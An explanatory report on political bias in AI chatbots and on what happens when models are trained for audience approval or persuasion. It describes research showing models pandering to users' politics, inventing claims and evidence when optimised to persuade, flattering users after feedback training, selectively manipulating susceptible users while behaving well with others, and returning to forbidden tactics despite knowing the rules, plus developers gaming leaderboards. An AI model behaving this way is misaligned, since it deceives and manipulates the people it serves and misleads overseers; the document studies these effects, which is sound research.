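| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

These percentages are consistent with a list of 30 questions, which would mean Grok gave 12 answers with only left-leaning arguments and 10 with only right-leaning ones. A difference of two answers is too small to establish a lean either way. But a nearly even split doesn't make the individual answers balanced, and Grok was one-sided on about 22 questions, compared with two for Gemini. On transgender rights, Grok gave only the conservative position, which matches Musk's own. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at the company adjusted its answers on that subject.

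### Why the measurements are in dispute

Arya was the most conservative chatbot in one comparison and mostly left-leaning or mixed in the other. Gab may have changed Arya in the months between the tests. The methods also differed. Brookings used the paid product and made Arya choose from a list of options, while the Post connected to the model directly and asked for a short essay. A company's instructions to its chatbot may not apply when outsiders connect to the model directly.

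OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, but the Post had asked each question five times and found the balance relatively stable. Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room for context. That is a fair complaint about the 30-word limit, but Westwood's team had found a lean to the left with longer answers.

Quizzes have different weaknesses. Brookings concedes that they oversimplify political beliefs, and OpenAI objects that they rarely resemble what people ask chatbots. They also measure only what a chatbot says when pressed to choose an answer. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to choose, while most of the others did so after one or two more prompts.

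OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own tests of political slant, in which AI models grade the answers. Hall, a paid adviser to Meta, argues that companies shouldn't grade their own models, and that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left material but only 2.0 percent of far-right material.

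The most serious objection is that a model's answers depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same questions to six leading models and changed only a short opening phrase, such as "As a conservative Republican". They compared each answer with Democrats' and Republicans' answers in Pew's opinion surveys. If 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans answer "yes" to a question, a model's "yes" is 20 points from the Democrats and 70 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. The table covers the 500 questions on which the parties differ most.

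| How the asker was described | Answers closer to Democrats, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single phrase shifted all six models from resembling Democrats to resembling Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models respond to a person they have been told nothing about as if that person wanted a liberal answer. When the researchers asked what such a person would like to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. When asked who the person was, the models usually guessed a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

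The models may partly have taken the phrase as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this but doubt that it explains the whole shift, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right. That is weak evidence, since the comparison covers only six models and those that started furthest left had the most room to move right.

The lean persisted when the asker seemed to be an ordinary person. Answers to a supposed student were almost the same as answers when no asker was described, and answers to a retiree or "ordinary American" were only slightly further right. The default lean is therefore real, but it doesn't show what answers a known conservative will get. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots also tend to favour certain parties in Denmark when people ask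 how to vote.

### One chatbot, different answers for different users

If chatbots adapt to each user, people could receive partisan answers without choosing a partisan product. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok do this. They had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a populist on the far right to an anti-establishment activist on the left, in three tones. Each character argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming its ideology. The researchers ran each combination of character and tone 100 times.

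In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards endorsing the user's opening view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. The researchers ended each conversation with the same factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to centrists and liberals more than 85 percent of the time, but to the far-right character only about 60 to 70 percent of the time. Grok did so about 75 percent of the time with liberals and 65 percent with the far-right character.

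The rest of the time, the chatbots tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" first when answering the far-right character, or said there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. They did not usually say the claim was true, but a reader could still come away less certain without having read a false statement.

The chatbots' answers on other facts hardly changed from character to character. Both chatbots denied that vaccines do more harm than good in over 90 percent of answers overall, although Grok fell slightly below that with some far-right characters. Few answers to any character blamed global warming on natural causes. The researchers suggest that chatbots adapt most where hedging is easy and expert consensus leaves more room for different answers.

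Pandering was strongest with the most extreme and confrontational characters. The characters also expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on the pandering ordinary users would experience.

### Do chatbots pull partisans towards the centre?

Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion in a Financial Times analysis published the same month, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He found that all the chatbots tested nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT's underlying model, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left.

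Burn-Murdoch used simulated users and 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. According to the news site Hvylya, half of the users had a persona based on a real person's beliefs, and the chatbots had no information about the politics of the other half. The analysis also accounted for which chatbots each party's supporters prefer, using YouGov polling data. Hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre when the chatbot had information about their politics.

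James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that the users were AI models, so no real person's opinion changed. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by weighting the original view at 80 percent and the chatbot's answer at 20 percent. According to Rosen-Birch, the study cited for this weighting tested models instructed to persuade people, and did not show that opinions generally move by a fifth.

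Part of the result also follows from the formula itself, which moderates any user whose chatbot leans the same way but less strongly. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right. A user at 9 who talks to a chatbot at 2 ends up at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, and a user at −9 who talks to one at −2 ends up at −7.6. The gap between them shrinks from 18 to 15.2, although each consulted a chatbot on their own side. If the first chatbot had pandered to its user by answering at 7, the user would still have moved from 9 to 8.6.

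The analysis is therefore better evidence about chatbots' answers than about their effect on people. It suggests that chatbots remain more moderate than committed partisans, even when they know the partisans' views. This is compatible with *AI Pandering*, because a chatbot can move towards a user's views without fully adopting them. But a flattered user might also become more confident or stop looking for other opinions, and the formula leaves out both effects.

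### Does a mass market reward accuracy?

The philosopher Dan Williams gives an economic reason to expect chatbots to be moderate and accurate. He argues that Musk can post misinformation to admirers on social media with few consequences, but an equally unreliable chatbot would lose customers because people also use it for work and other practical matters. According to Hvylya, AI companies are competing for huge numbers of users who differ in politics and nationality, so answers that only one camp trusts would limit their sales. Williams calls the result "technocratising" because it gives expert opinion more influence. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to his essay.

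In *Pro-social media*, Matthews expects the same thing for a technical reason: models with such similar training tend to give similar accounts of events. In Matthews's example, users asked Grok whether a man had been justified in using lethal force in a politically charged incident. Grok said he had not, which annoyed many conservatives who had come to the conversation through Musk. Such agreement limits partisanship, though the models may also agree on errors.

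Grok is the best test of the economic argument, because its owner has strong views and has tried to build them in. A 2025 update meant to make it less politically correct led it to post antisemitic and extremist messages and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI withdrew the changes, apologised and deleted the posts. Williams doubts that a company can make a model spread conspiracy theories and keep it reliable on everything else, but he concedes that the current situation may be temporary. Musk's overnight change to Grok's answer about Western civilisation also shows that an owner can adjust a single subject without ruining the product.

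The evidence that chatbots are accurate is also weaker than Williams's argument would predict. The research company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). These errors are separate from slant. The wrong date for a primary misleads voters in both parties, and a chatbot can argue only for abolishing the electoral college without getting any facts wrong.

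Users may not notice such errors, or may not care enough to leave. Few Americans use AI to help them understand politics, according to a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites. Most customers probably choose a chatbot for other reasons, so a company can lose few of them over bad political answers. This weakens the reward for accuracy, but also for partisanship.

The history of the news business suggests that a mass market may not last. Hall cites research showing that in 1870 almost 90 percent of the urban American dailies that covered politics advertised a party affiliation. Newspapers later began to compete on neutral facts too, and for decades a rule required broadcasters to present contrasting views. Cable television, talk radio and the internet then let outlets serve smaller partisan audiences. Burn-Murdoch compares AI with radio and television, which were expensive to enter. Training a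 leading model is also expensive, but launching a partisan chatbot need not be, since Truth Social could build on Perplexity.

At a conference described by the Hoover Institution, several participants expected a market of models with different political values, where people would choose among them using published measures of slant. They accepted that this could create echo chambers, but preferred it to a few companies imposing their beliefs on everyone. The researcher David Rozado had already built one model that leaned left, one that leaned right and one designed to reduce polarization.

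### Two camps, but not two sets of answers

Users on X are sorting along partisan lines, but the chatbots don't yet slant in opposite directions, as they would in a polarized equilibrium. Grok is to the right of most rivals in the latest tests, but it gives left-leaning answers to many questions and often rates Republicans' posts as inaccurate. The openly conservative products are small, erratic or dependent on a mainstream supplier. Among the large general-purpose chatbots, the evidence points more strongly to a shared left lean than to a partisan split, with Gemini as a partial exception.

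The arrangement doesn't look stable either. If users strongly wanted answers that confirm their views, a right-leaning product should be able to win many of them from rivals that all lean left. Only 8 percent of adults use Grok, though people may also avoid it because of its owner or its scandals. Companies still change their models every few months, so nobody can tell whether they have settled into positions that suit them.

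Personalisation could divide the public even if rival chatbots do not split into partisan camps. By adapting to its users, ChatGPT could give liberals and conservatives different accounts of the same election. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that personalisation was the answer to disagreements about what counts as neutral.

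## What happens to accuracy when models are trained to win an audience?

A chatbot that panders to its users may be repeating what earned approval in training. Developers already fine-tune models on people's ratings, and a company that wants customers, votes or clicks can go further and train a model on whatever its audience picks. That should make the model more popular, but the effect on accuracy depends on what the audience rewards and whether anyone has a reason to point out mistakes.

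### Training on the message that wins

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two messages per product, candidate or article and was told to stay faithful to the source text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who chose which product they would buy, which candidate they would vote for or which post they would "like". El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

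The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new items per task. A model that had learned nothing useful would win half the time. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5 percent of contests over social media posts, 53.0 percent over campaign statements and 50.5 percent over sales pitches. Llama won 52.4, 54.9 and 55.9 percent, respectively.

GPT-4o checked the messages for several problems, and human reviewers agreed with it on 88 of 100 sampled messages. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before training and after text feedback.

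| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

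The paper's abstract reports relative changes, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its social media disinformation fell by more than two percentage points, so a model can win more "likes" without producing more disinformation.

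The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen, trained with the simpler method. Llama's own rise in disinformation was slightly larger, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the harm in this case. But harm and success did not always rise together. When Qwen was trained with the simpler method to sell products, its sales barely rose, while its misleading pitches increased from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024.

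### Invented numbers and invented voters

These results count a message as disinformation only if GPT-4o found a number in it that was missing from the source text. This test caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. It would also catch a true statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere, and miss a false claim without a number in it. Populist rhetoric means phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which may be undesirable but aren't factual errors.

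The results also depended on who the simulated voters were. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

The only test with human participants covered sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, very close to what the simulation predicted. Nobody tested whether real voters or social media users would react the same way, or whether shoppers would still prefer a pitch after learning that part of it was untrue.

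The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't tell which facts a model had made up. El and Zou accept that real users might recognize fabrication and punish it. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model and promoted the same thing, so the model couldn't win by exposing a rival's false claims. El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but they did not compare a market with rivals to one with a single seller. Their experiment shows the effects of training on an audience's choices, but not whether more competitors would make those effects worse.

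### Persuading real people about politics

In a much larger study with real people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was trying to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of claims, its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

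Most claims were accurate, at 81 percent overall. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models send whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models train on transcripts of persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
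| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive was telling the model to give facts and evidence. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

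The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People responded to the quantity of information, and models that produced more of it made more mistakes.

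The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. It produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, while the average set-up produced 5.6, 16.0 percent of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, but also about 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9, with nobody else in the conversation to say which claims were accurate.

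A model may become even less accurate if it trains long enough on persuasion alone. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and there was no defence lawyer. The prosecutor had a list of the real evidence and earned a higher reward the more it raised the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When trained with a sceptical juror, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. Here, arguments containing false evidence did tend to leave the juror more convinced. That may be because the juror was a model, or because people can recognise a false claim about British politics more easily than one about a forgotten trial.

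### When users' approval becomes the target

Companies have already trained chatbots on approval from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on ChatGPT's answers. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably added to the shift.

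*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that assistants from several developers wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned their answers, and repeated users' errors. It concluded that the human ratings used in training were probably part of the cause, because raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Meta trained a version of Llama partly on the "Love" reactions, shown as hearts, that Meta AI users can give to messages. This has commercial appeal, since *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week later. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them, but it was more bubbly and scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model learned to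 end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" They recommend checking factual accuracy separately, because the heart score mainly measures a positive tone.

Average scores can hide manipulation of a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes simulations in which only 2 percent of users were open to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

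Developers also compete for approval on public leaderboards. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same question and pick the better one. Rankings influence which models people use and how much money developers make, so *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined how a dishonest developer might cheat. It found that manipulation could raise the ranking of nearly every model tested.

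*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accuses several leading companies of gaming the Arena. It found, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best one's score. This inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. If chance typically shifts each variant's score by 10 points, the best of ten will score about 15 points above its true level on average. The Arena's operators dispute the extent of the problems.

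Even when people vote honestly, their votes are a weak test of accuracy. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that rankings based on such votes favour answers that seem helpful and do little to penalise factual errors.

### Why persuasion helped in debates

These results appear to contradict Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) goes further, arguing that training models to win debates can teach reasoning that transfers to new problems better than the reasoning they learn from training on correct answers.

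The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. El and Zou, Hackenburg and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues looked for falsehoods in what the models wrote, while in the debate experiments researchers counted how often the judge reached the right verdict. One debater must defend the wrong answer, so the judge can still choose the right answer after reading a transcript full of misleading claims.

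The experiments also put the models in different situations. The last two rows of the table come from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

| What the model trained on | What the audience had to decide | Did anyone argue the other side? | Could the audience trust quotations? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts | Which one they liked | No | No | More falsehoods in most cases |
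| Political conversations | Their own opinion | No | No | Usually fewer accurate claims |
| Old Bailey trials | Whether the defendant was guilty | No | No | Many more invented claims |
| Stories, arguing alone | Which answer was right | No | Yes | Judge no more accurate |
| Stories, arguing against an opponent | Which answer was right | Yes | Yes | Judge 4 points more accurate |

The two story experiments are the best comparison because they used the same kind of model, the same questions and the same judge. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge saw only the passages that the models quoted. As training went on, the debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted, while the models that argued alone quoted 70 percent less, although that drop was barely statistically significant. The models that argued alone also mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the training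 judge did equally well with a different one, but this was much less true of the models that argued alone, which seem to have learned tricks that suited one particular judge.

An opponent helped mainly by giving the judge a second case to consider, and less by replying. Judges were right 68 percent of the time after hearing one side. Averaging two separate judgments, one for each side, raised that to 72 percent. Reading both cases together raised it to 75 percent, and letting the two sides answer each other raised it to 77 percent. However, only the debates in which the two sides answered each other became more useful to the judge as the models became more persuasive.

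Showing a judge two messages side by side does not always stop a model from misleading it. In mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to mislead the judge even sooner when the judge chose between two of its solutions than when the judge saw one at a time. The story debaters had to defend opposite answers, so each had a reason to find evidence against the other. But two solutions from one model can contain the same mistake, and neither includes criticism of the other. The paired messages in *Moloch's Bargain* had the same weakness, as do the paired answers on a leaderboard.

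Asking the audience to judge the truth isn't enough to keep arguments accurate either. The Old Bailey juror had to decide a question of fact, and the prosecutors still invented evidence. Having an opponent isn't enough without some check on evidence, since Kenton and colleagues' critics and Chen and colleagues' debaters both had opponents and still invented it. The AI writers on Community Notes are an intermediate case. Some of them train on predicted approval, but raters from both camps can open the sources they cite.

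### Penalising falsehoods instead

A developer who can't supply an opponent could penalise false claims during training. Wei and colleagues tried this by having another model look for 11 dishonest or coercive tactics and subtracting points for each one it found. The prosecutors' use of these tactics fell by more than half. Threats and pressure were easier to remove than distortions of the evidence.

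Other remedies worked less well. Prosecutors that were told which tactics were forbidden went back to using them as training continued, even when their private reasoning showed that they knew the rules. Training prosecutors to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

The penalty limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Starting with honest examples from a stronger model reduced this effect but did not remove it. A company that trains its model this way may therefore lose part of its audience to a rival that doesn't.
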